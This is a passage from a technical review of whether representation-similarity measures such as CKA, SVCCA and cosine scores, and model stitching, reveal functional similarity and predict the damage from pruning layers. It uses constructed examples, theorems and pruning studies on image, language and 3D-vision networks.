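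Csiszárik and colleagues also compared CKA with the performance of the stitched networks and found that a score did not reliably indicate how well a network would perform. Stitched networks that performed well could have different scores. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) gives CKA some theoretical support by showing that kernel alignment, the quantity behind CKA, can be used to bound the error after stitching. But a bound only limits how large the error can be, and a loose bound is compatible with the poor correspondence between CKA and performance that Csiszárik and colleagues observed.

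Other researchers took successful stitching as evidence that networks had learned a common solution. Csiszárik and colleagues report that Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, working independently in 2021, could stitch even a transformer to a residual network. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) reports that Bansal and colleagues argued that networks of the same design with very different internal representations would fail to stitch.

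Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Model Stitching*, found unexpectedly high accuracy when they stitched small residual networks together. According to Smith and colleagues, late layers of one network could feed much earlier layers of another. Those layers are at different stages of the computation, so a successful stitch does not show that they do the same job.

### Stitching networks that use different information

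Smith and colleagues trained two networks to rely on different cues in images of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. One learned to name the digit when the colour was random, and the other learned to name the colour when the digit was random. They then stitched the colour network's early layers to the digit network's later layers, using images in which each digit always had its own colour. At every layer they tried, the stitched network was more accurate than the digit network alone.

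Some information about shape might have leaked through the colour network, so they trained a new one on plain patches of colour, without digits. They stitched it to a network trained on grey digits and used only colour patches to train and test the connector. The digit network was 99% accurate on its own task, and the stitched network was 100% accurate at naming colours. The connector had learned to map each colour to a representation that the later layers classified as a digit.

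The early network was unnecessary. Smith and colleagues generated clusters of random numbers, one for each class, and fed them through a connector into a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Accuracy was below 5% at the first two stitching points, 97% at the third and 100% at the remaining three. The ResNet-50 was 76% accurate on real photographs. They also stitched a digit network to itself so that it called every 0 a 1, every 1 a 2, and so on. This worked especially well in the later layers.

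They suggest that stitching succeeds largely because the representations form well-separated clusters. A linear map can send one set of clusters to another, whatever the clusters stand for. Accuracy fell when they added more noise around each cluster, which supports this explanation. But several of these experiments depart from the usual procedure by training the connector on a different task from the later network's own. The first colour experiment does not, and it alone shows that two networks can appear compatible under stitching when they rely on different cues.

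Clusters may also account for part of a high CKA. In the last layer before the output, Kornblith and colleagues found that two copies of a CIFAR-10 network shared only about 10 of 64 dimensions, and CIFAR-10 has ten classes. But when they computed CKA separately within each class, the scores were similar to those for all images together, so the copies must also represent some of the differences between images of the same class in a similar way.

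A failed stitch is also hard to interpret, because training may not have found a good connector. Smith and colleagues could not stitch a network trained on images with scrambled textures to an ordinary ImageNet network. They think this is probably because the first network was not very accurate.

### A stricter version of stitching

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a test that also considers which differences between inputs each network ignores. It works as follows:

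1. Take a real image and record its activations in network A at the stitching point.
2. Start from random noise and adjust it until it produces almost the same activations in A. To A's later layers, the artificial image is now nearly indistinguishable from the real one.
3. Show the artificial images to network B on its own and record its responses.
4. Train the connector on the artificial images so that the stitched network reproduces those responses.
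5. Test the stitched network on real images, and measure how closely its predictions agree with B's.

If A and B rely on the same features, B, like A, responds to an artificial image much as it does to the real one, and the connector learns a useful map. Otherwise, B's responses to the two images are largely unrelated, and the connector learns the wrong map.

Athanasiadis and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training one network on ordinary photographs and another on photographs with added coloured pixels that revealed the class. The second network did barely better than guessing when the pixels were removed, so it had learned almost nothing about the objects. The two networks' deep layers still scored as highly similar under ordinary stitching. Under the stricter test, agreement quickly dropped to chance, but it stayed higher for two ordinary networks that differed only in their starting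 weights.

Ordinary connectors could also use coloured pixels that were new to both networks, so the connector itself was solving part of the task. The stricter test greatly reduced this. Ordinary stitching had also suggested that networks trained to resist adversarial examples (images with small changes designed to cause errors) work much like standard ones. The stricter test showed differences between the two kinds, and greater similarity among the resistant networks.

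The test is stricter than ordinary stitching only when the connector is trained to reproduce B's own responses. When Athanasiadis and colleagues trained the connector on the correct labels instead, the test behaved like ordinary stitching. They tested only image classifiers, and they acknowledge that nobody has an independent measure of true functional similarity to check the results against.

### Does any measure win?

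CKA does well at matching layers, but that is only one way to test a similarity measure. The ReSi benchmark compares measures far more widely, using six tests on 14 network designs and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two tests compare similarity scores with differences in how networks behave, measured by their accuracy and individual predictions. Three check whether a measure groups together networks that had the same kind of training, for example on data with a planted shortcut. The last checks whether layers closer together in a network score as more similar.

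No measure did best across all the tests and types of data. Ding and colleagues had reached a similar result with fewer measures. A measure's success at one task is therefore weak evidence that it suits another, and a measure that orders layers correctly may still predict poorly whether two networks give the same answers.

Comparing two networks' answers directly, without a similarity score, can fail to show that they do different things. In the experiments of Smith and colleagues, the colour and digit networks both gave the right answers as long as each digit had its own colour. Their answers would differ only on images that broke this link, such as a 3 on the background that usually went with a 7.

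## Could a layer that barely changes the representation still be indispensable?

Yes, and a network with one layer and four possible inputs is enough to show it. A similar network shows that a layer can also change a representation almost completely and still be useless.

### A small update that carries the answer

As before, let s and t be two properties, each either +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. Each input reaches a residual layer as

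x = (10s, 10t, 0)

The network's task is to output the product st, which is 1 when the two properties match and −1 when they differ. The layer computes this product and adds it to the third coordinate:

output = (10s, 10t, st)

Two ordinary neurons can do this. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input if that is positive, and 0 otherwise, so ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) equals |x₁ − x₂|. This difference is 0 when the properties match and 20 when they don't, which gives

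st = 1 − |x₁ − x₂| ÷ 10

The final step of the network, the readout, returns the third coordinate and ignores the other two.

The similarity scores hardly register the layer. The variances are 100, 100 and 0 before it and 100, 100 and 1 after it, so

CKA = 20,000 ÷ (√20,000 × √20,001) = 0.99998

Together, s and t account for 200/201 of the output's variance, or 99.5%, so SVCCA's filter discards st and the score is exactly 1. The score would be 1 even without the filter, because SVCCA averages over the directions of the smaller representation, and the input has only two. The cosine between input and output is √(200/201), or 0.9975, so the cosine score is 0.0025.

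If we remove the layer, the third coordinate is always 0, and the network can only guess. Even if we retrain the readout, the best linear one gets only three of the four inputs right. A linear readout answers according to the sign of as + bt + c, for some numbers a, b and c. It is right on the two matching inputs only if a + b + c and −a − b + c are both positive, and adding these shows that c must be positive. It is right on the other two only if a − b + c and −a + b + c are both negative, so c must be negative. Since c can't be both, no linear readout gets all four inputs right. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, a standard example of a task that no linear classifier can solve.

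The update can be even smaller. If the layer writes εst instead of st, and the readout multiplies the third coordinate by 1/ε, the network's output stays the same. The cosine score is then about ε²/400, and CKA falls short of 1 by about ε⁴/40,000. With ε = 0.1, these two quantities are 0.000025 and 0.0000000025. For any cut-off above zero on either quantity, a small enough ε puts the layer below it, even though the network still needs that layer.

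*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) gives the usual justification for ignoring such layers, that very high similarity between adjacent layers means the later one "contributes little new information" and is therefore highly redundant. Strictly speaking, no deterministic layer contributes new information, because its input already determines its output. The layer here puts the information into a form the readout can use. A linear probe for st would detect the difference, since its accuracy would be at most 75% before the layer and 100% after it, but the analyst would have to know to look for st.

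### A large update that nothing uses

Now suppose the layer writes 100st to the third coordinate and the task is to output s. The readout takes the sign of the first coordinate, which the layer does not change.

| | Layer writes st, task is st | Layer writes 100st, task is s |
|---|---|---|
| CKA between input and output | 0.99998 | 0.014 |
| SVCCA (99% of variance) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cosine between input and output | 0.9975 | 0.14 |
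| Accuracy with the layer | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy without the layer | 50% | 100% |

By every score in the table, the second layer changes the representation far more than the first, yet only the second can be removed. SVCCA is 0.5 because st now holds 98% of the output's variance, so the 99% rule keeps only one other direction.

A better comparison of input with output would not help, because no such score depends on the readout. If the first network's readout returned the first coordinate instead of the third, the layer would become redundant, but none of its scores would change.

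### The theorem for transformers

One might hope that a real architecture rules out such examples. Hinostroza and colleagues prove that transformers do not. Take any set of distinct inputs with class labels, and any small ε > 0. Then there is a transformer for which all of the following hold:

- One of its intermediate layers has a cosine score of exactly ε, and every other layer has a higher score.
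- The transformer classifies every input correctly.
- Without that one layer, it classifies every input wrongly.

A method that deletes the lowest-scoring layer first would therefore begin with the one whose loss takes accuracy from 100% to zero.

The proof needs only three layers. In its simplest version, every input belongs to class A and starts as the same vector. The readout chooses A if the first coordinate is larger than the second, and B otherwise. With one convenient choice of numbers, the steps are:

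| Step | Resulting vector | Cosine score of the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 1, 0) | |
| Layer 1 adds 100 to the third coordinate | (0, 1, 100) | 0.99 |
| Layer 2 adds 1 to the first coordinate | (1, 1, 100) | 0.00005 |
| Layer 3 adds 100 times the first coordinate to itself and clears the third | (101, 1, 0) | 0.99 |

With all three layers, the answer is A. Without layer 2, the first coordinate is 0 when it reaches layer 3, so multiplying it by 100 there leaves it at 0. The final vector is (0, 1, 0), and the answer is B.

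Hinostroza and colleagues identify two factors. The first is a snowball effect, in which later layers amplify a subtle change. The second is that some coordinates don't affect the answer, so other layers can earn high scores just by writing large values there. In this example, the 100 in the third coordinate also lowers layer 2's score. Without it, layer 2 would turn (0, 1, 0) into (1, 1, 0) and score 0.29.

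The full proof handles any labels. The starting vector marks each input's class in a set of coordinates that the readout ignores. Layer 2 copies the mark into the coordinates that the readout uses. Layer 3 amplifies the copy and also adds a weak vote for a wrong class, which normally has no effect. If layer 2 is missing, the wrong vote is the only one left, which is why accuracy drops to zero and not just to chance. (With an odd number of classes, the vote for the middle class happens to be correct, so the construction needs a small adjustment.)

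The theorem concerns the cosine score, but CKA fails on the same construction. Layer 1 adds the same constant to every input, which CKA removes by centring. Layer 2 makes a second copy of the class mark, which doubles every dot product between centred inputs. Uniform scaling doesn't change CKA, so the CKA between layer 2's input and output is exactly 1.

The proof shows that such a transformer is possible, but not that training tends to produce one. It builds the transformer to suit the dataset, with attention modules that output nothing and a starting vector that already contains the label. Retraining could also repair the damage in this construction, because a new readout could take the class directly from the starting vector. The XOR layer is the stronger example in that respect.

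### Why an exact match is a special case

Removing a layer whose output is identical to its input has no effect, as Hinostroza and colleagues accept, but it doesn't follow that removing a layer whose output is nearly identical to its input has almost no effect.

In any one network, if we keep the other layers fixed and shrink one layer's update toward zero, the effect of removing that update also shrinks toward zero, provided the later layers respond continuously. But continuity alone doesn't determine how small the update must be before it is safe to remove. The theorem shows that no single threshold works for all transformers, because for any ε there is a transformer that amplifies an update of size ε into a complete change of answer.

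A layer can get a perfect score and still change the representation in ways that affect later layers. CKA is 1 for a layer that only rotates the representation, and the cosine score is 0 for a layer that changes only the lengths of vectors. Even a layer that leaves the representations of all the test inputs unchanged may not be safe to remove, since it may change the representations of other inputs.

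Cosines also make updates look smaller than they are. If an update is at right angles to the input and r times as long, the cosine between input and output is

1 ÷ √(1 + r²)

For small r, the cosine score is about r²/2, so an update a tenth as long as the input scores only 0.005. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* uses the label "idle" for a group of layers whose similarities exceed 95%. A cosine of 0.95 can occur even when the update is a third as long as the input.

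### The missing premise

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, argue for removing layers that barely change the representation. The final state of a residual network is the sum of the initial encoding and every layer's update. If the updates were numerous and independent, losing one might not matter. But each layer computes its update from the sum so far, so deleting a layer gives the next one an input it was not trained on, which they say should in general be very damaging. They argue that if the representation changes slowly from layer to layer, this mismatch is small, and so is the change in the next layer's output.

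That last step assumes that the next layer doesn't magnify the mismatch. Any conclusion about the network's output requires the same assumption about every layer after that. Gromov and colleagues acknowledge that any deletion has a cascading effect, so they expect deleting an early layer to do more harm than deleting a late one.

A Lipschitz bound makes the missing premise precise. Let g be everything that comes after the layer in question. A number K is a Lipschitz bound for g if the distance between two outputs is never more than K times the distance between the corresponding inputs:

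‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ K‖x − y‖

The layer passes on x + f(x), and without the layer g receives x instead. The output therefore changes by at most K‖f(x)‖. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. If the winner leads by a margin m, a change shorter than m/√2 cannot alter the choice. So the valid form of the argument is:

1. The layer's update is never longer than δ on the inputs of interest.
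2. The rest of the network has a Lipschitz bound of K.
3. Kδ is less than m/√2 on all those inputs.
4. Therefore, removing the layer changes none of the network's answers on them.

A similarity score is evidence only about the first premise, and only loose evidence, because it measures the update relative to the input. In the XOR example, the readout has a K of 1 and the update has a length of 1, which is just enough to move an output of 1 or −1 to the boundary at 0. If the layer writes 0.1·st and the readout multiplies by 10, K is 10 and the product of K and the update's length is still 1.

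### Can anyone supply the premise?

*ModHiFi* (Kashyap, Murti and colleagues, 2025) proves that when part of a layer is removed, the expected squared error in the network's final output is at most C² times the expected squared error in that layer's own output, where C is the product of the Lipschitz bounds of the later layers. Transformers complicate this because they rescale each vector to a standard length, which magnifies small differences without limit as vectors approach zero. Kashyap and colleagues checked several trained models and found that the vectors entering this step stayed well away from zero, with minimum lengths between about 0.2 and 60, so the bound exists in practice.

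However, the worst-case bound can be too loose to use. For ResNet-50, the worst-case constants reached 38 orders of magnitude. When Kashyap and colleagues removed random parts of layers, the squared error grew only 10 to 50 times, which means the error's length grew by a factor of about 3 to 7. These measurements are reassuring about random damage, but removing a whole layer's update is different because training shaped that update together with the layers that use it.

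Enforcing a small bound during training is possible, but it lowers accuracy. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 145 million parameters on internet text. A model with a bound below 10 predicted the next token correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. Even then, the model's activations stayed far below the worst case the bound allows. The largest on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 for the ordinary model. The true amplification is probably far below the bound, but computing it exactly is intractable for large networks.

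Some designs make the premise much easier to satisfy. Gibson and Reisinger (2026), in *Outputs Converge Faster than Hidden States in Trained Deep ResNets*, study residual networks that divide every layer's update by the number of layers, L. Suppose that, before this division, each update has a length of at most a and a Lipschitz bound of c. Each later layer can then stretch a difference by a factor of at most 1 + c/L, and all of them together by at most

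(1 + c/L)ᴸ < eᶜ

Deleting one layer therefore changes the final state by less than aeᶜ/L. With 100 layers and c = 1, this is under 3% of a. With c = 5, it is about 1.5a, so the guarantee is useful only for a much deeper network. In this setting a small update does imply a small effect, but this is true of every layer, and together the layers produce the entire change in the representation. The argument therefore justifies removing only one layer. Standard transformers don't divide their updates in this way.

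### How trained networks treat small changes

Although there is no usable guarantee, both of the theorem's ingredients occur in trained networks. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that language models have a few activations that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest and nearly independent of the input, much like the 100 in the third coordinate. Hinostroza and colleagues also point out that many moderate values could replace the single large one. As an example of the snowball effect, they cite layer 16 of the language model OLMo, which has a very low cosine score but whose removal reduces accuracy by an average of 66% over ten datasets.

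*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) measures amplification directly. Perturbations that changed the direction of a model's activation vectors grew from a length of 5.0 to 123.8 by the final layer, a factor of about 25. Perturbations of the same initial size that changed only the vectors' lengths grew by a factor of 7.8, even though the cosine score is unaffected by such changes.

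*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. After an experimenter added a vector to a model's residual stream, the cosine between the disturbed and undisturbed streams returned toward 1 over the following layers, and the disturbance shrank exponentially along its original direction. The paper interprets this as the network actively damping perturbations. But streams with a cosine near 1 can still differ in an important way, as the XOR layer shows, and a disturbance that fades along one direction may have moved into others. The two sets of results are also compatible if the whole stream grows faster than the disturbance.

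The direction of a change may matter more than its size. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, calculated how an extremely small change at one layer of a language model affects the final state. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, the response to changes at the first layer was concentrated in about seven effective directions. The early layers amplify a few directions and suppress the rest. Training creates most of this concentration. In OLMo 3 7B, the effective number of directions fell from about 326 before training to 42 after it. A small change in one of the amplified directions would therefore affect the output much more than most random changes of the same size.

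These measurements do not show which kind of change a layer's own update is. Some evidence suggests that changes do not systematically snowball, at least from one layer to the next. Fernando and Guitchounts found hardly more than a chance match between the directions in which one layer responds most strongly and those to which the next layer is most sensitive. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* reports a similar pattern in two small Pythia language models. In the smaller one, training roughly tripled the average rate at which single layers stretch small changes, from 0.75 to 2.32 on a logarithmic scale. The rate for the whole stack rose only from 0.87 to about 1.1, because consecutive layers stretched different directions.

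Amplification also depends on the input. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) identifies regions of activation space within which small changes hardly affect a transformer's output. The output is highly sensitive to small changes at the boundaries between regions, and the regions become more sharply defined with training and with model size. A small update can therefore change the prediction if it crosses a boundary, even though an update of the same length within a region has little effect. A cosine score averaged over tokens does not distinguish these two cases, so a layer could be irrelevant for most tokens and decisive for a few.

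The gradient of the output with respect to the stream takes the later layers into account. It gives the rate at which the output changes as each coordinate of the stream changes, and computing it for every layer takes only one backward pass. The dot product of a layer's update and the gradient estimates the effect of removing that layer. This works in both constructed examples. When the readout returns the third coordinate, the gradient is (0, 0, 1), and its dot product with the update (0, 0, st) is st, which is what the network loses. When the readout depends only on the first coordinate, the dot product with (0, 0, 100st) is 0. But the estimate assumes that the output responds in proportion to the change. In the middle of a stable region, the gradient is close to zero even if the update is large enough to cross a boundary. Checking whether the update crosses one requires an ablation, which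 runs the later layers with and without the update.

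## How well does similarity predict the damage from removing a layer?

Researchers have deleted thousands of layers and groups of layers and compared the damage with similarity scores. The correlation was about 0.9 in one 3D-vision model, moderate in several language models and roughly zero in another. These results may vary because the models differ, or because the studies used different scores and measured different kinds of damage.

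### Deleting layers that look alike

Nguyen and colleagues traced long runs of similar layers in image classifiers to one dominant principal component. They also tested whether the network needs those layers, first by training a linear probe on every layer. Probe accuracy rose steadily with depth in networks without a run of similar layers, but hardly improved across the run in networks that had one.

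They then deleted residual layers one after another without restoring any, working backwards from the end of each of the network's three stages and leaving the residual connections in place. Deletions from the middle stage had little effect on test accuracy in networks with a run of similar layers, but did more harm in networks without one. This comparison is important because Veit and colleagues had already shown that a long residual network tolerates the loss of almost any single layer.

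However, these networks had more capacity than they needed. The runs appeared when a network was large relative to its training data, and Nguyen and colleagues could produce them in narrower networks by training on fewer images. The result may therefore not hold for a model that has to use more of its capacity. Later work also found that a few images with plain backgrounds cause the runs, so the flat probe accuracy is a better explanation than the CKA scores for why the deletions were harmless on all the other images.

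### Comparing a network with and without a layer

Pons, Yamamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Layer Pruning Through Similarity Metric Perspective*, used CKA to prune image classifiers, with good results. Their method works as follows:

1. Run training images through the full network and record the representation just before the final classification step.
2. Delete one candidate layer, without retraining, and record the same representation again.
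3. Compute the CKA between the two recordings.
4. Do this for every candidate, and permanently delete the one with the highest CKA.
5. Fine-tune the network, which means training it a little further, and start again.

| Network and dataset | Layers deleted | Computation saved | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 75% | +0.08 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 47 | 88% | −0.41 |
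| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 7 | 45% | −0.90 |

(Each "layer" here is a residual block of two or three convolutions.)

This differs from comparing a layer's input with its output, because step 2 is an ablation. The later layers run on the altered input, so the score includes their effect on the change. For example, the XOR layer turns (10s, 10t, 0) into (10s, 10t, st), and the CKA between its input and output is 0.99998. If a later layer multiplies the third coordinate by 100, the final representation is (10s, 10t, 100st) with the XOR layer and (10s, 10t, 0) without it. The CKA between those is 0.014, so the method would correctly keep the XOR layer.

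It would still be wrong if the amplification happened in the final classification step, after the representations are recorded. The two final representations would then be (10s, 10t, st) and (10s, 10t, 0), with a CKA of 0.99998, although the network without the layer would do no better than chance. Something similar happens in language models. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) reports that after half the layers were removed, accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, fell to chance, even though the remaining layers kept a high CKA with the deep layers of the original model.

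The accuracies Pons and colleagues report also depend on the fine-tuning, which can make up for a bad choice of layer. Their method beat most of the alternatives they list, but on ImageNet, an older pruning method that saved the same 45% of computation lost 0.67 points, while theirs lost 0.90. Their results show that the whole procedure works but are weaker evidence that CKA ranks the layers correctly.

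### Pruning language models by cosine score

For language models, most of the early evidence came from two pruning studies of 2024. Men and colleagues deleted the layers with the lowest input–output cosine scores. Gromov and colleagues deleted a run of n consecutive layers at once. They chose the run for which this distance was smallest:

d = arccos(cosine between the vector entering the run and the vector leaving it) ÷ π

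They measured similarity at the last token of each text and averaged it over many texts. After deleting layers, they could briefly fine-tune the model to repair the resulting mismatch. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, stayed nearly flat as they deleted more layers, then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing.

| Model | Share of layers deleted when MMLU accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 family | 45–55% |
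| Mistral-7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 25% |
| Qwen family | 20% |

These experiments show that some language models can lose many layers and still answer exam questions. They are weaker evidence that the similarity score predicts which layers can be removed, because Gromov and colleagues also tried a rule that ignores similarity. It deletes the deepest layers first but always keeps the last one. After fine-tuning, this rule did nearly as well. Men and colleagues also found that deleting the deepest layers first gave good results on MMLU, although it gave worse perplexity than using their score.

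The cosine score may do little more than restate depth, for a reason that Men and colleagues work out themselves. In most current language models, each layer rescales its input to a standard length before processing it. Its update therefore has about the same length however long the residual stream has become. If the updates all have length a and lie at right angles to one another, the stream after L updates has length a√L, and the next update is 1/√L times as long. So

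cosine score = 1 − 1 ÷ √(1 + 1/L) ≈ 1 ÷ (2L)

The score is 0.11 after 4 updates and 0.015 after 32. This calculation describes a network with random weights, but Men and colleagues also found high similarity in the deep layers of trained models, and they take it as a reason to expect those layers to matter less. This is partly fair, because the next layer also rescales its input, so a relatively short update only slightly changes what that layer receives. But the score would fall with depth whatever the deep layers compute.

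### Testing the cosine score layer by layer

Hinostroza and colleagues tested the score directly by deleting layers one at a time from Mistral, Pythia and OLMo, without fine-tuning, and measuring accuracy on ten datasets that included science questions, mathematics, code and ordinary web text. They calculated the damage with the necessity formula but counted only accuracy above chance, so a layer's necessity is 1 if removing it reduces accuracy to chance.

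If the cosine score worked perfectly, removing a layer with a higher score would always reduce accuracy more, and the correlation between score and change in accuracy would be close to −1.

| Model | Correlation | Variation in damage that the score accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | −0.46 | 21% |
| Mistral | −0.23 | 5% |
| OLMo | −0.15 | 2% |

The correlations leave out the first two and last two layers. Including them would probably have made the score look better, but these layers are so obviously important that an engineer doesn't need a score to find them. The correlations also pool all ten datasets. A layer's cosine score hardly changes from one dataset to another, but the damage from removing the layer varies, so no score of this kind could have had a correlation close to −1.

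Hinostroza and colleagues also report that the score gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. This figure overstates the problem because it counts a layer ranked 11th instead of 12th as an error. With 28 layers, random ranking would be wrong 96.4% of the time. The error rate is 53.6% if we count only the errors that the researchers consider substantial. Individual failures are more informative than these rates. Deleting layer 16 of OLMo, the low-scoring layer whose removal lowers accuracy by an average of 66%, reduced accuracy to chance level on the harder half of ARC.

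They then used several criteria to remove a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B, again without fine-tuning, and averaged its accuracy over eight benchmarks. Each criterion needs sample data. In one version they used the training set of the benchmark being tested, and in the other they used a mixture from all eight.

| Criterion for choosing layers | Mean accuracy, data from the same benchmark | Mean accuracy, mixed data |
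|---|---|---|
| No layers removed | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Measured accuracy without the layer | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Input–output cosine score | 59.5% | 60.1% |
| Cosine between the model's outputs with and without the layer | 57.6% | 56.2% |
| Measured perplexity without the layer | 54.9% | 47.1% |

Guessing would average about 34%. Measuring accuracy without the layer was clearly the best method, but the cosine score beat the table's two other criteria that also run the model without the layer. An ablation predicts damage to the behaviour it measures, and a model can have low perplexity on a sample of text without giving correct answers. The accuracy criterion had the same weakness. When Hinostroza and colleagues computed it only on C4, a collection of web text, mean accuracy on the benchmarks fell to 50.2%. With the cosine score, mean accuracy was about 60% whichever dataset they used.

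The cosine score was also much cheaper. Choosing the layers took an average of 9 minutes, compared with 4.6 hours for measured accuracy.

Fine-tuning narrowed the gap between the criteria. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, a model with a quarter of its layers removed recovered to 60.5 when the layers were chosen by the accuracy criterion and 59.6 when they were chosen by the cosine score. Models with randomly chosen layers removed did about as well. With half the layers removed, the results were 42.2 for accuracy, 31.2 for cosine and 20.5 for random choice. So the cosine score does help identify which layers to keep, but a test that removes only a few layers and then retrains the model may not show that a good criterion is better than random choice.

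### When one layer depends on another

Kim and Lim looked for a cause of removal damage that similarity scores might miss, namely that a later layer may rely on what an earlier one wrote. Let f₁ be the update computed by the earlier layer and f₂ the update computed by the later one. If the residual stream arrives as x, the later layer writes f₂(x + f₁(x)). Without the earlier layer, it would write f₂(x). The connected component of the two layers is the difference:

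δ = f₂(x + f₁(x)) − f₂(x)

Four runs also give δ, which equals the final state with both layers, minus the states with only the first and only the second, plus the state with neither. Kim and Lim divide the length of δ by the length of the update that the later layer actually writes. The result is 0 if the later layer writes the same thing with or without the earlier one, 1 if δ is as long as the update, and more than 1 if δ is longer.

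For example, suppose the first layer adds st to the third coordinate of (10s, 10t, 0), and the second layer adds four times the third coordinate's value to it. Together they produce (10s, 10t, 5st). Without the first layer, the second would add nothing, so the ratio is 1. But the CKA between the second layer's input and output is 0.986.

They measured this ratio in OLMo-1B, Amber-7B and five sizes of Pythia. For adjacent layers, its typical value rose from between 0.30 and 0.43 at the start of training, or at the earliest available checkpoint, to between 0.52 and 0.80 at the end. To see whether the models use the connected component, they subtracted δ from the stream just after the second layer. This multiplied perplexity by between 2.3 and 218, depending on the model. Subtracting a random vector of the same length did less harm in every model, multiplying perplexity by between 1.2 and 18.6.

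Pairs of layers with a higher CKA tended to have a smaller connected component in all seven models, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.66. This suggests that similar layers depend on each other less, which gives some support to similarity-based pruning. Kim and Lim then tested CKA against actual removal by deleting runs of two, three or four consecutive layers and measuring perplexity on Wikipedia text. They computed the rank correlation between a run's CKA and the perplexity after its removal. A good predictor would have a correlation close to −1.

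| Model | Original perplexity | Without the two most similar layers | Without the two least similar layers | Rank correlation, runs of 2 to 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 34.7 | 68.2 | 139.4 | −0.57 to −0.71 |
| Pythia-1B | 30.4 | 76.3 | 233.1 | −0.59 to −0.81 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 26.1 | 50.8 | 216.0 | −0.54 to −0.66 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 22.0 | 36.4 | 141.7 | −0.44 to −0.60 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 19.3 | 32.4 | 178.5 | −0.59 to −0.70 |
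| OLMo-1B | 24.4 | 88.9 | 901.9 | −0.69 to −0.71 |
| Amber-7B | 11.0 | 55.7 | 26.9 | −0.07 to +0.18 |

CKA similarity predicted the order of damage fairly well in the first six models but failed in Amber-7B, where deleting the most similar pair of layers did more harm than deleting the least similar pair. The same happened in Amber-7B with runs of three and four layers.

Even where the ranking was good, it only showed which deletions were likely to do less harm than others, and a high CKA did not mean that a pair was safe to delete. Removing the most similar pair raised perplexity by at least 65% in every model and more than tripled it in OLMo-1B.

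The least similar pair was also near the start of the network in all seven models. Removing early layers usually does a lot of damage, so CKA's predictions may have been right for the first six models largely because it scored those layers as dissimilar. In Amber-7B, deleting layers 1 and 2 was fairly harmless, while deleting layers 27 and 28 of 32 was not, but CKA ranked the two pairs in the opposite order.

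The connected component did better on Amber-7B, with rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.57 in the right direction, but it did badly elsewhere, with a correlation of only 0.05 for pairs in Pythia-1B. It had the stronger correlation in 12 of the 21 combinations of model and run length, and CKA had the stronger one in the other 9. Kim and Lim give two reasons for these failures. Similarity compares two states at a time, so it cannot detect a computation that needs three or more layers, and a layer with a small connected component may still make a large contribution of its own.

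Their result for OLMo appears to conflict with the correlation of −0.15 that Hinostroza and colleagues found. But their own study used a 16-layer OLMo, measured similarity with CKA, removed runs of layers, and tested perplexity on one kind of text. Hinostroza and colleagues used a 32-layer OLMo, measured similarity with the cosine score, removed single layers (excluding the outermost ones), and tested accuracy on ten datasets. Nobody has varied these choices one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

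### A 3D-vision model where similarity works

The best evidence in favour of similarity scores comes from Zhang, Caesar and colleagues (2026), in *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?*. They studied three transformers, VGGT, π³ and VGGT-Ω, which use several photographs of a scene to estimate its 3D shape and the camera positions. They deleted every possible run of consecutive layers from each model's main stack of 36 or 48 layers, 3,018 runs in all. They measured the damage as the increase in error relative to the true camera positions and shapes, using seven error measures and four datasets.

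In VGGT-Ω, cosine similarity and CCA between the input and output of each run in the intact model had correlations above 0.90 with the measured damage, and CKA had a correlation of about 0.9. The CKA values were the closest to the damage, with an average error of 0.12 after rescaling, compared with about 0.25 for the other two.

Part of this correlation reflects the length of the runs. A run of 30 layers changes the representation more than a single layer, and deleting it also does more harm, so almost any measure of change would correlate with damage across all lengths. The other studies compared single layers or runs of equal length, which is a harder test. But Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that fixed the number of deleted layers. They used CKA to choose up to two runs to delete, and compared the resulting model with one pruned by measured damage. The two models performed about equally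 well for VGGT-Ω and π³. For VGGT, the model pruned by CKA did worse once more than 16 of the 48 layers were removed.

Depth alone can't explain this success as easily as it can in language models. In all three models, most of the removable layers were early, with a smaller group near the end, and deleting the layers in between did the most harm. A rule borrowed from language models, such as deleting deep layers first, would have missed the early group, while the similarity scores broadly identified both groups.

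The damage from deleting two separate runs of layers was also close to the sum of the damage from deleting each alone, at least within these two groups of layers. This makes scores for individual runs more useful, because one can add them to predict the damage from deleting a combination. In language models, however, Hinostroza and colleagues found that deleting one layer could make another more or less important.

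### The verdict depends on the task

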